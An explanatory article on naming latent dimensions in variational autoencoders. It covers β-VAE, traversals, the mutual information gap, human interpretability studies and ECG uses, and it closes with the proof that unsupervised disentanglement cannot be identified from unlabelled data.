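# Named latent dimensions and the impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement

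## What is a named latent dimension, and where does its name come from?

Some neural networks compress each input into a few numbers and then rebuild the input from those numbers alone. A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels holds 49,152 values, and such a network may reduce it to ten. Each of the ten is a latent dimension, and together they form the photograph's representation. In the usual set-up, nobody tells the network what any dimension should stand for. After training, a researcher changes one number while holding the others fixed, looks at how the rebuilt picture changes, and names the dimension accordingly, for example "size", "rotation" or "age".

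The practice assumes that a small number of underlying properties explain most of the differences between inputs. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe this as a two-step process. The process first draws values for a few properties, such as which object appears in a picture and where it stands, and then produces the picture from those values. These properties are called the factors of variation. Nobody has a complete list of them for photographs of the real world, but researchers can choose them when they generate synthetic pictures. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2017) generated 737,280 black-and-white images by combining three shapes with 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 angles of rotation, so the true factors of every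 image are known.

What counts as a factor also depends on the task. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) gives the example of describing fruit in photographs. The fruit's type, colour and size are factors, while the background and shadows are nuisances, which change the picture but don't matter to the description.

Researchers have wanted one number per factor since at least the early 2010s. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, concluded that the most robust way to learn features was to disentangle as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as practical. Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) argued that anyone who could identify and separate the factors would have "almost solved the learning problem", because most later tasks depend on only one or a few factors, which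 a learner could then focus on. By 2017 Higgins and colleagues hoped for representations that many tasks could reuse, and for systems that could reason about unfamiliar inputs by recombining familiar factors. With one number per factor, a designer could also tilt a generated letter without changing anything else, and an engineer who knew what each number meant might see what a prediction was based on.

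### The encoder, the decoder and the objective

Most of this work uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013). A VAE consists of two networks trained together. The encoder takes an image and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent dimension. The program then draws one random value per dimension from the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. The decoder is trained to reproduce the image from those values alone.

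Higgins and colleagues added a single weight, β, to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss}(x) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction error}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{divergence from the prior}}$$

Here *x* is the image, *z* is the list of latent values, *q(z|x)* is the encoder's set of bell curves for that image, and *p(x|z)* is the probability the decoder assigns to the image given the latent values. The prior *p(z)* is a fixed reference distribution in which each dimension independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

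The first term is large when the decoder's output looks unlike the original. On its own, it would push the encoder to pack as much detail as it could into the latent values. The second term counteracts this. For a single dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, the term is zero, and the drawn value is pure noise that gives the decoder no information about the image. If it outputs mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 for some image, the drawn value is precise and therefore informative, and the term is about 3.8. Training therefore uses a dimension only where doing so improves reconstruction by more than it increases the second term.

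With β = 1 the formula is the ordinary VAE, and a larger β increases the penalty. Higgins and colleagues reasoned that a network under this pressure would learn the most efficient code, and that for data built from independent factors this code would give each factor its own dimension. They supported this hypothesis with experiments. They also found that reconstructions grow blurrier as β rises, and that factors that change only a few pixels can drop out of the representation. A β that is too low or too high leaves the factors mixed. The best value varies widely across datasets. They used 4 for the synthetic shapes, 5 for pictures of chairs and 250 for celebrity portraits. Researchers are still working on how to choose β, and *L-VAE* (2025) learns it during training.

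When there are no labels, Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing β by looking at how the decoded images change as each dimension varies. On the synthetic shapes, this choice closely matched the one given by their numerical score. But the person who names the dimensions may then have already chosen the network because its dimensions looked easy to name.

### From a row of images to a word

The naming procedure itself is short.

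1. Run one image through the encoder and keep the resulting latent values.
2. Choose one dimension and a range of values for it. Hold all the others fixed.
3. Step through the range, and run the decoder at each step.
4. Lay the decoded images side by side. This row is a traversal. Repeat it from a few other starting images.
5. Look along the rows and write down a word for what changes.

The range is a matter of convention. Higgins and colleagues covered three standard deviations either side of the prior's mean. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (Pastrana, 2022) covered −5 to 5 in ten steps, using a network with ten latent dimensions and a data set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

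Pastrana's results include both a failure and a success at the last step. With β = 10 and no labels, one traversal turned an 8 into a 6 at one end and a 3 at the other, and no visual property of the digits accounted for the change. Pastrana then trained a version that also received each digit's label. Seven of its ten dimensions changed nothing visible, and Pastrana named the other three "line weight", "tilt" and "width".

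A person names a latent dimension by looking at its traversal, and the name may fit only loosely. On celebrity portraits, Higgins and colleagues found a single dimension whose traversal ran from an elderly man to a younger woman, and they labelled it "age/gender". They wrote that latent dimensions are not guaranteed to match the factors people find intuitive, though in their experience such matches were very common.

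### Zoom level: a case from shortcut detection

In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) used these names to look for shortcuts in a data set's latent dimensions. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in one data set but has no bearing on the task. A classifier that relies on it does well on test data from the same source and fails elsewhere.

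One of their six data sets holds 2,533 photographs from a lemon-grading collection, each labelled good quality, bad quality or empty background. They began with 32 latent dimensions and β = 1, cut the number until every remaining dimension varied about as much as the prior, and then raised β as far as they could without making any dimension uninformative. That left ten dimensions and β = 3. They ran every photograph through the encoder and ranked the dimensions by how well each one separated the labels, measured both by how far apart the label groups lay along the dimension and by how much weight a simple classifier placed on it. Dimension 2 ranked first on distance and second on weight.

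A person then looked at the traversal of dimension 2, a row of images in which its value ran from −3.75 to 3.64, the lowest and highest in the data set, while the other nine dimensions stayed fixed. The camera seemed to move closer to the lemon or further away along the row, so the person named the dimension "zoom level". Close-ups tended to show bad lemons and distant shots good ones, so a classifier could learn to grade fruit partly by camera distance. As far as Müller and colleagues knew, nobody had reported this shortcut before.

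As a second check, they sorted the real photographs by their value on dimension 2 and displayed the 27 lowest and the 27 highest. The same pattern appeared. This is better evidence than the traversal because it uses no images from the decoder. The name is still open to doubt, though, because bad lemons also have brown patches, and a dimension that responded to browning as well as distance could sort the photographs in much the same way.

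Müller and colleagues argue that a human judge is unavoidable, because a network has only the statistics of its data set, and these cannot establish that camera distance is irrelevant to a lemon's quality. In their method, the judge only has to interpret traversals. A traversal can reveal what a heatmap, which colours the regions of an image behind a prediction, tends to miss. On celebrity portraits, where hair colour was correlated with gender, the heatmaps highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, while traversing dimension 26 visibly changed the person's gender.

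The paper cites the 2019 theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which shows that unlabelled data alone cannot determine which dimensions correspond to which factors. It also acknowledges that one dimension can hold two concepts. In chest X-rays from a COVID-19 data set, for example, changing the patient's position could also change the appearance of the lungs. The dimension that carries a given feature can also differ from one training run to the next, so a name such as "zoom level" for dimension 2 applies only to one trained network.

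### What "disentangled" means, and one way to score it

In the usual informal sense, a representation is disentangled when each latent dimension responds to only one factor of variation, and entangled otherwise. Almudévar and Ortega point out that some researchers use the converse, that a change in one factor should move only one dimension. The definitions can disagree. On the synthetic shapes, the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues gave horizontal position, vertical position and size a dimension each, but spread rotation over two, which seemed to hold the cosine and sine of the angle. Neither of the two mixed rotation with anything else, so they meet the usual definition, but they fail the converse because turning the shape moves both.

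No formal definition of disentanglement is generally accepted. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, proposed one based on symmetries, meaning the transformations the world allows, and presented it as the first formal definition. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) drops the requirement that factors line up with single dimensions. Each factor needs only its own direction, at right angles to the others, and that direction may combine many dimensions, so there is little point in naming individual dimensions under this definition. Almudévar and Ortega object to the common assumption that factors are independent. Most bananas are yellow, so a dimension that captures shape perfectly will also carry some information about colour. They instead ask whether the dimension carries any further information about colour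 once the shape is known. The definition of a factor is also still disputed, and *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) criticises the habit of equating factors with statistically independent quantities.

For all that, researchers needed numbers to compare methods with. A widely used one is the mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy, written *H*, is the uncertainty to begin with. For *K* known factors *v₁* to *v_K*,

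$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j;v_k)\Big)$$

where *I* is mutual information and *j*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the dimension with the most information about factor *k*. The score takes the best dimension for each factor, subtracts the runner-up, divides by the factor's entropy and averages. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two factors, size and position, each with four equally likely values and so an entropy of 2 bits:

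- Size: the best dimension carries 1.8 bits and the next 0.2, so the gap is (1.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.8.
- Position: the best carries 1.0 bit and the next 0.9, so the gap is (1.0 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.05.

The MIG is the average, 0.425. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest value so that a representation scores lower when two dimensions share a factor. The rotation pair in the synthetic shapes would therefore score close to zero on rotation. However, the MIG does not penalize a dimension for mixing factors. If one dimension fully recorded both size and position, and no other dimension held any information about either, the MIG would be a perfect 1. Other scores weigh these two faults differently.

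MIG scores from two papers are comparable only if both were calculated the same way. Chen and colleagues computed the MIG on the randomly drawn latent values, whereas Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used the encoder's means, sorted into 20 bins. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both versions and finds that the score is lower on the drawn values because of the noise in them.

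Every version needs the true value of each factor for each image. The synthetic shapes come with those values, but the lemon photographs come with quality labels and not camera distances, so nobody can compute a MIG for "zoom level" from the existing data. Someone could measure how much of each frame the lemon fills and compare that with dimension 2. Müller and colleagues instead relied on the judge's reading and the sorted photographs.

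## Can a dimension pass visual inspection and still mix several factors?

A dimension can pass visual inspection and still mix several factors. Calling a dimension "zoom level" implies that it responds to camera distance and to little else. A person can check the first part in seconds by looking along a traversal, but a row of images is poor evidence for the second, because the person may not notice other changes.

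*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) describes traversals as useful for showing that a model has failed to separate the factors, but unreliable for comparing methods. A fair comparison would mean inspecting many traversals, from several starting images, at several points during training and across runs with different random seeds, and the judgements would still be subjective. For data sets whose true factors were unknown, however, the paper accepted that visual inspection was the only viable option at the time.

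### What a row of images leaves out

Changes in some factors are invisible from some starting images. Take a curve made of a straight line plus a sine wave. If the wave's height is close to zero, the curve is almost straight, and changing the wave's frequency changes almost nothing. A traversal that started from this curve would suggest that the frequency dimension does nothing. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed people pictures of such curves. Participants struggled to see changes in frequency when the wave's height was low. They also struggled to see changes in height when the frequency was low, because a slow wave looks like a change of slope.

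The range matters too. Each of Pastrana's rows showed ten pictures at values from −5 to 5, so neighbouring pictures were about one unit apart and four of them lay beyond −3 or 3. Under the prior, fewer than three values in a thousand fall that far out. Much of each row therefore shows pictures that the decoder rarely had to produce in training, and only about six pictures cover the region that holds nearly all real images.

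A traversal also moves one dimension at a time, but that dimension's effect can depend on the values of the others. A dimension might turn the object when a second dimension is high and stretch it when the second is low. Ten dimensions with seven values each have about 282 million combinations, and a full set of traversals from one starting image covers at most 70 of them.

Finally, a traversal tests only the decoder. The researcher sets the latent value by hand, so the encoder plays no part after the first step. But people use the encoder's output when they sort photographs by a named dimension or feed that dimension to a classifier.

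The two halves can disagree. Suppose, as an illustration, that *a* is the distance of the camera from a lemon, *b* is how brown the lemon is, and the decoder works like this:

$$a = z_1 + 0.5\,z_2, \qquad b = z_2$$

Changing *z₁* alone changes only distance, so its traversal is clean. But an encoder that correctly reverses this decoder must output *z₁* = *a* − 0.5*b*, which mixes distance and browning. If two lemons are photographed from the same distance and one is two units browner, their "zoom level" values differ by one unit. This mixing shows up in the traversal of *z₂*, where distance and browning change together.

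If distance and browning are independent, this arrangement makes *z₁* and *z₂* correlated. The second term of the VAE's loss discourages that correlation but doesn't rule it out, and Locatello and colleagues found correlated dimensions among the 12,000 models they trained. Müller and colleagues did test the encoder when they sorted real photographs by their value on dimension 2, but they still relied on a person to spot whatever varied.

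### A mixture of twenty degrees

Dimensions can also mix factors without being correlated at all. The numbers in this example are again an illustration and come from no trained model. Let *a* and *b* be two independent factors, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the network learns them rotated by 20 degrees:

$$z_1 = 0.94\,a + 0.34\,b, \qquad z_2 = -0.34\,a + 0.94\,b$$

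The 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. Reversing the rotation shows that, in a traversal of *z₁* with *z₂* fixed, each unit step moves *a* by 0.94 and *b* by 0.34.

Suppose *a* is an object's horizontal position and *b* its brightness. One unit of *a* moves the object 10 pixels, and one unit of *b* changes its brightness by 2 levels on a scale of 256. As *z₁* runs from −3 to 3, the object travels about 56 pixels and brightens by about 4 levels. Most viewers would see an object crossing the frame and name the dimension "horizontal position".

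Brightness still accounts for about 12% (0.34²) of the variance of *z₁*. Measured by mutual information, as in the mutual information gap, *z₁* carries about 0.09 bits about brightness and about 1.5 bits about position. Among images whose value on *z₁* is 2, about 77% are brighter than average. A classifier given only *z₁*, under the name "horizontal position", could use this brightness information if brightness predicted its labels. Clamping *z₁* to remove position from a decision would also remove some of the brightness and leave some of the position in *z₂*.

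The share grows quickly with the angle, from 3% at 10 degrees to 25% at 30 degrees and 50% at 45 degrees. Whether a viewer notices also depends on how visible *b* is. If *b* were the object's size, the same 20-degree rotation would change the size by two standard deviations along the row, and many people would see it. Anyone who had the true brightness of a hundred images could find the mixture by correlating brightness with *z₁*, since a correlation of 0.34 would stand out in a sample of that size.

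### Published rows in which two things change

The mixtures reported in the literature are the visible ones. In *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, Wang and Yao (2024) trained a generative adversarial network on handwritten digits. This method trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Their model had one ten-way dimension for the digit and two continuous dimensions that ideally would match width and rotation. When they fixed the digit at 5 and varied the "rotation" dimension, some of the images came out as 0s and 6s. In another row of images, the digit stayed the same but its width changed as it turned.

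Similar mixtures appeared in other datasets. On the synthetic shapes, the rotation dimension also changed the shape, and the dimension for horizontal position also rotated the object. On a set of clothing pictures, changing the thickness also changed the type of garment. On the digit images, someone who looked only at rows where the digit stayed the same could have labeled the dimension "rotation" and missed that it also changed the digit.

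Wang and Yao chose these rows for contrast, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. The rows come from a version of their network without its penalty on total correlation, which measures how far a set of variables is from being statistically independent. With the penalty, digit and width did not change along the rows they printed, though Wang and Yao acknowledge that some images may still show slight entanglement.

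A model with a good score can also have traversal rows that mix several properties. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) shows traversals for the model with the highest MIG on each data set. On 3D Shapes, a collection of pictures of a single object in a coloured room, almost every row changed one property, but the rows for shape and scale were still mixed. On MPI3D, which shows objects held by a robot arm, one row mixed shape with scale and another mixed camera height with shape. Rows in the same set can also differ in how many properties they change. In the 3D Shapes traversals in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025), the third row changes the angle and leaves the colours, size and shape alone, while the first row changes several attributes at once.

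A mixture is hardest to detect when the factors are correlated in the data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports that when object size was correlated with viewing angle in 3D Shapes images, models trained on them learned dimensions that mixed the two. Standard scores, averaged over all the factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger. When the scores covered only the two correlated factors, DCI, which is calculated from how heavily a predictor of each factor relies on each dimension, was the only one that tracked the mixing. The others, including MIG, showed a weak trend or none.

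Visual inspection sometimes reveals a problem that a score misses. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports that every model tested on the synthetic shapes did nearly perfectly on the score proposed by Higgins and colleagues. In the traversals, however, generally only two of the five dimensions looked well learnt, and even those might have been entangled. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, a model that ignored the shapes' orientation altogether got a perfect result on the same score. Visual inspection and scoring catch different faults, so a dimension that passes one test still needs the other.

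### What people understand when they use the dimensions

All these judgements came from researchers inspecting their own models. Ross and colleagues at Harvard tested whether other people could make sense of the dimensions. As far as they knew, nobody had compared disentanglement scores with human understanding before.

The study used two tasks. In the single-dimension task, which is close to ordinary traversal reading, a participant saw one picture and guessed whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high. For help, they could look either at traversals, with five starting images and seven steps each, or at groups of example pictures with low, medium and high values. In the interactive reconstruction task, a participant saw a picture next to a target and adjusted a control for each dimension until the two matched. The screen updated as the controls moved and showed the percentage of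 agreement. The match had to reach 90% on the synthetic data and 75% on handwritten digits, and participants could skip a target after 30 or 45 seconds.

Ross and colleagues began with two data sets whose true factors they knew, the synthetic shapes and a set they called Sinelines. Sinelines held 64-point curves made from a line and a sine wave, with five factors: slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase. On each data set they compared three models with five dimensions. One was a plain autoencoder, which lacks the VAE's noise and its pull towards the prior. The others were an ordinary VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose controls were the true factors.

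Ninety people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Each of the six combinations of data set and task had 15 participants, who worked with all three models. The last column below gives the scores for guesses made with the help of example pictures. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Data set | Model | MIG | Targets matched | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
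| Synthetic shapes | Plain autoencoder | 0.03 | 15% | 61% |
| Synthetic shapes | VAE | 0.09 | 51% | 76% |
| Synthetic shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.03 | 34% | 81% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.15 | 63% | 67% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 65% |

The matching task ranked the models in the expected order on both data sets, but the guessing task did not. On Sinelines, people did best at guessing with the most entangled model. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they required a p-value below 0.00011. The gap in matching between the plain autoencoder and the true factors was significant at that threshold on both data sets, but no difference in the guessing task was.

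In the version with traversals, participants looked at the synthetic shapes and rated the statement "The dial makes sense" from 1 to 5. The average was 3.37 for the plain autoencoder, which thoroughly mixed the factors, and 3.41 for the true factors, where each control did a single thing. Participants' confidence in their answers was also almost identical, at 3.45 and 3.44. They felt they understood the two about equally well, so a row that looks clean may still mix several factors.

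Some of the trouble came from the pictures. A rotation close to zero looks the same as one close to a full turn, so participants could hardly tell "low" from "high". They answered almost every question about vertical position correctly but struggled with horizontal position, where the object moved in the same direction as the row of pictures. Participants could also often answer without understanding what the dimensions meant. In a small pilot study in which people talked through their reasoning, one participant formed hypotheses about the dimensions' meanings but found them irrelevant to the answers, and another matched the pictures by eye.

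People discovered mixtures with sliders. A pilot participant using the VAE on the synthetic shapes worked out that the third slider changed the object's size and the first two moved it diagonally, so each of those two mixed horizontal and vertical position. This agreed with the mutual information between the model's dimensions and the true factors. But people did not find everything with sliders. On Sinelines, participants rated the VAE's difficulty at 4.07 out of 7 and that of the true factors at 4.00, although the VAE's MIG was only 0.15.

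### Ten people label the same digits

Handwritten digits have no known list of factors, which makes them closer to the cases where people normally name dimensions. Ross and colleagues asked ten students to match digits, talk as they worked and type a label beside any control they could describe. Each student used the plain autoencoder, a β-TCVAE and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE, and half the students had versions with five continuous dimensions. The β-TCVAE, which comes from the paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced MIG, is a VAE with an extra penalty on total correlation. The semi-supervised version adds a control for the digit, learnt from labels.

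For the five-dimensional models, the published list has at most five labels for the plain autoencoder, 16 for the β-TCVAE and 25 for the semi-supervised version. On average, 20% of participants could label any dimension of the plain autoencoder, while every participant could label at least one dimension of the other two models.

The labels agreed most for the semi-supervised model. Five people described its second continuous dimension as "ccw" (counter-clockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw". In the ten-dimensional version, all five participants labeled the same dimension "thick" or "thickness". But they disagreed about the first dimension of the five-dimensional version, which one person called "up", another "Widthish", a third "paint white" and a fourth "rotate cw, change focus".

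The β-TCVAE was trained without digit labels, and its dimensions show the same mixture that Wang and Yao found. One person called its third dimension "diagonal" and another called it "rotate", but a third wrote "4-5-3" because the digit changed as the slider moved. The labels for the fifth were "ccw", "6-7" and "7-6?". Someone who read only the first label for either dimension would have thought it controlled only tilt. One participant felt able to write down what the β-TCVAE's controls meant, but worried that this understanding "might not be accurate".

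A larger online study of the digits, with 15 people for each model, supported the same conclusion. With five dimensions, participants matched 38% of targets with the plain autoencoder, 40% with the ordinary VAE, 51% with InfoGAN (a generative adversarial network trained to make its images depend strongly on certain latent values), 62% with the β-TCVAE and 73% with the semi-supervised model. With ten dimensions, the plain autoencoder's figure fell to 35%. This is an overestimate because Ross and colleagues kept only people who had matched at least one target, which excluded more than half of those who tried this model.

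These results are the best evidence that training for disentanglement makes dimensions easier for people to name, but the clearest gaps were between the plain autoencoder and the semi-supervised model, which was trained with digit labels. The ordinary VAE, the usual starting point for naming dimensions, did barely better than the plain autoencoder. Only five people labelled dimensions for each size of model.

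Ross and colleagues also considered whether some models were easier only because they could draw fewer pictures, so that random adjustments would reach the target sooner. The β-TCVAE reconstructed digits least accurately, which fits that explanation. But the semi-supervised model reconstructed them more accurately, so it could draw more pictures than the β-TCVAE, and people still did better with it. Participants also improved most consistently over successive questions with the models they found understandable, which suggests they were learning what the controls did.

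Agreement among participants is still weaker evidence than accuracy. If five people independently write "thickness", that shows thickness is the most noticeable effect, but all five are likely to overlook a faint second factor like the one in the 20-degree example. The sliders improve on a few fixed rows by showing the whole decoder, but both the starting picture and the target are the decoder's own output. No participant had to predict what value the encoder would give a real handwritten digit.

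### Reading dimensions in heartbeats

Medical researchers use the same approach on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Nobody has a complete list of the true factors behind an ECG, and a dimension's name could influence what doctors conclude about a patient. Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, trained a VAE on more than a million recordings from a Boston hospital, each reduced to one representative heartbeat lasting 0.8 seconds. Using a single beat probably makes the dimensions easier to interpret. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* observes that factors learnt from whole rhythm strips reflect complex patterns over several beats, which would be hard to sum up in a word.

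The VAE used 20 of its 30 available dimensions. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues tried seven values of β between 0.1 and 10 and chose 0.25, well below the ordinary VAE's 1, after comparing reconstruction accuracy and looking at the traversals. The reconstructions had an average correlation of 0.94 with the original beats in the Boston test set.

To see what each dimension meant, they varied it by up to three standard deviations either side of its mean while holding the other 19 at their averages. Every test therefore started from the same average heartbeat, so effects that appear only in unusual hearts might not have shown. They concluded that the dimensions represented independent ECG traits. As confirmation, they noted that the dimensions were almost uncorrelated in recordings from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Only one pair, dimensions 7 and 9, had a correlation above 0.3, at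 0.31.

Low correlation is weaker confirmation than it seems, because in the 20-degree example *z₁* and *z₂* are completely uncorrelated and both are still mixtures. It is, however, evidence against the kind of fault in the lemon example, where the traversal looks clean but the encoder responds to two factors.

The genetic results also leave open whether a dimension mixes several factors. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues tested common genetic variants for links with each dimension and found 65 associated regions of the genome, 27 of which had no association with conventional ECG measurements in the same data. They also reported that dimensions only weakly correlated across people shared much of their genetic basis. One explanation is that the same genes influence several separate traits of the heartbeat.

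Mixing would produce the same pattern. Suppose *a* and *b* are separate traits with no genes in common, and that genes account for 40% of the variation in *a* and 10% of that in *b*. Rotating them by 20 degrees gives *z₁* and *z₂*, which are still uncorrelated across people but have a genetic correlation of about −0.43. The variants would be just as real in either case, but their interpretation would change, because a variant that affects only *b* would also appear to influence the trait *z₁* was named after.

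Cardiologists have argued about how much such dimensions explain. Yamaguchi (2022), in *The explainability of the latent variables is limited to the synthesis*, held that they explain only how the decoder half of the network produces ECGs. Van De Leur, Hassink and Van Es (2022), in *Variational auto-encoders improve explainability over currently employed heatmap methods*, defended VAEs as an improvement on heatmaps. Both can be right, since a traversal can improve on a heatmap without showing what the encoder responded to in a particular patient.

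ECGs allow one check that the lemon photographs did not, because doctors already measure many properties of a heartbeat. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues correlated their dimensions with conventional ECG measurements and with the size and structure of the heart on MRI scans. This kind of comparison uses the encoder's values for real patients, and it can reveal a second factor too faint to see in a traversal, if someone has measured that factor.

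## Why can unlabelled data alone not settle what each dimension means?

Cardiologists could compare the heartbeat dimensions with measurements they already had. Most people who name latent dimensions have only the images, and images alone can't settle what each dimension means, however many there are or however good the method is. Four pictures are enough to show why.

Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, describe a set of faces that differ only in gender and age. Suppose that one fair coin decides the gender in each picture and another decides the age, so the four kinds of face turn up equally often. A model has to describe each face with two bits. Here are two ways to do it:

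| Face | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| Old woman | 0 1 | 1 1 |
| Young man | 1 0 | 0 1 |
| Old man | 1 1 | 1 0 |

In code A, the first bit is gender and the second is age, so the code is disentangled. In code B, flipping the first bit turns a young woman into an old man. Both codes use each of the four bit pairs a quarter of the time, so their bits are independent and have zero total correlation. A decoder for either code produces the same four faces equally often.

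Code B's dimensions are also easy to misname. Its first bit is 1 for every old face and 0 for every young one, so anyone sorting photographs by that bit would call it "age" and find no exceptions. But flipping the bit changes the decoded face's gender as well as its age. As in the lemon example, the name fits the encoder but not the decoder.

There are 24 ways to assign the four pairs of bits to the four faces, and all give independent fair bits. Eight are disentangled, and they differ only in which bit comes first and which value means "old" or "male". Each of the other 16 has a bit that groups young women with old men. People find that grouping strange because of what they know about faces, but nothing in the frequencies of the pictures rules it out.

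This tie depends on the coins being fair. If 60% of the faces were men and 70% were old, the bits of code B would no longer be independent, because the second bit would be 1 for 40% of old faces and 60% of young ones. A method that looked for independent bits would reject code B and the rest of the 16. But most factors that people name, such as size, position or camera distance, vary continuously, and for these the tie remains whatever the probabilities are.

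### Rotating two bell curves

Take *a* and *b* from the 20-degree example again, two independent factors that each follow the standard bell curve. Their joint density is

$$p(a,b)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(a^2+b^2)/2}$$

The joint density of *a* and *b* depends only on *a*² + *b*², the squared distance from the centre, which a rotation about the centre does not change. The rotated pair therefore has exactly the same distribution as the original pair at any angle, including the 20 degrees of the earlier mixture.

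Suppose one decoder produces pictures from *a* and *b*. A second decoder could take the rotated pair, rotate it back and then do whatever the first one does, so it would produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. The second decoder need not be more complicated, because many decoders begin by multiplying the latent values by a table of weights, and a different table of the same size can also undo the rotation.

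Statisticians met this difficulty long before neural networks. In factor analysis, a researcher might explain pupils' marks in many subjects by a few underlying abilities, but any rotation of those abilities explains the marks equally well. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes this old problem and its classical solution, which applies when the observations are weighted sums of the factors. If the factors do not follow bell curves, rotating them changes their distribution, which makes them identifiable.

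Suppose two independent factors, *a* and *b*, are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the pairs fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which middle values of each coordinate are more common than extreme ones and the coordinates are no longer independent. Anyone who knew that the factors were independent could therefore rule out the rotated coordinates.

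A neural network can do much more than add and multiply, however. It can also bend the diamond back into a square.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this can always be done. Let **z** = (*z*₁, …, *z_d*), with *d* > 1, be random factors with a joint density that is a product of separate densities, $p(\mathbf{z})=\prod_{i=1}^{d}p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many bijective functions $f:\operatorname{supp}(\mathbf{z})\to\operatorname{supp}(\mathbf{z})$ that satisfy both of these conditions:

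$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf{u})}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\quad\text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

$$P(\mathbf{z}\le\mathbf{u})=P(f(\mathbf{z})\le\mathbf{u})\quad\text{for all }\mathbf{u}\in\operatorname{supp}(\mathbf{z})$$

The support, written supp, is the set of values the factors can take. A bijective function pairs these values one to one, so *f* loses no information. The first condition is that no entry is zero in the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives showing how much each output changes with each input. Exceptions are allowed only at points with total probability zero. Changing any one old factor therefore changes every new one, and Locatello and colleagues call **z** and *f*(**z**) "completely entangled". The second condition is that the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent.

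The proof builds *f* in four steps.

1. **Replace each factor by its percentile.** Let $g_i(z_i)$ be the probability that factor *i* is at most $z_i$. Whatever distribution the factor had, its percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. **Turn each percentile into a bell-curve value.** Let $h_i$ be the function that takes a percentile to the point at that percentile on the standard bell curve. The factors are now independent bell-curve variables. Nothing has mixed so far, because each new value depends on one old factor.
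3. **Mix them.** Multiply by an orthogonal matrix *A*, which means a rotation or a reflection, chosen so that none of its entries is zero.
4. **Undo steps 2 and 1.** Convert each mixed value to a percentile, and convert the percentile to a value with the original distribution of factor *i*.

In one line,

$$f(\mathbf{u})=g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(\mathbf{u})))\big)$$

The construction needs a matrix *A* with no zero entries, whatever the number of dimensions. Locatello and colleagues take a list of numbers **v** whose squares add up to 1 and set $A=I-2\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}$, where *I* is the identity matrix. The diagonal entries are $1-2v_i^2$ and the off-diagonal entries are $-2v_iv_j$. (The paper omits the 2 in the latter, a slip that does not affect the argument.) They set $v_1^2=\alpha$, with α anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and share the remainder equally among the other squares. No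 entry of *A* is then zero, and each α gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many functions *f*.

For ten factors, α = 0.1 gives a matrix with 0.8 on the diagonal and −0.2 everywhere else. Each new Gaussian value then gets 64% of its variance from one old factor and 4% from each of the other nine. Such a dimension is completely entangled by the theorem's definition, but someone looking at its traversal could easily mistake it for a disentangled one.

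**The distribution is unchanged.** After step 2 the values are independent and each has variance 1, so their covariance matrix is *I*. After step 3 the covariance matrix is $AA^{\top}$, which is also *I* because *A* is orthogonal. Jointly normal variables with covariance matrix *I* are independent, so step 4 starts from independent standard normal variables and restores each factor's original distribution.

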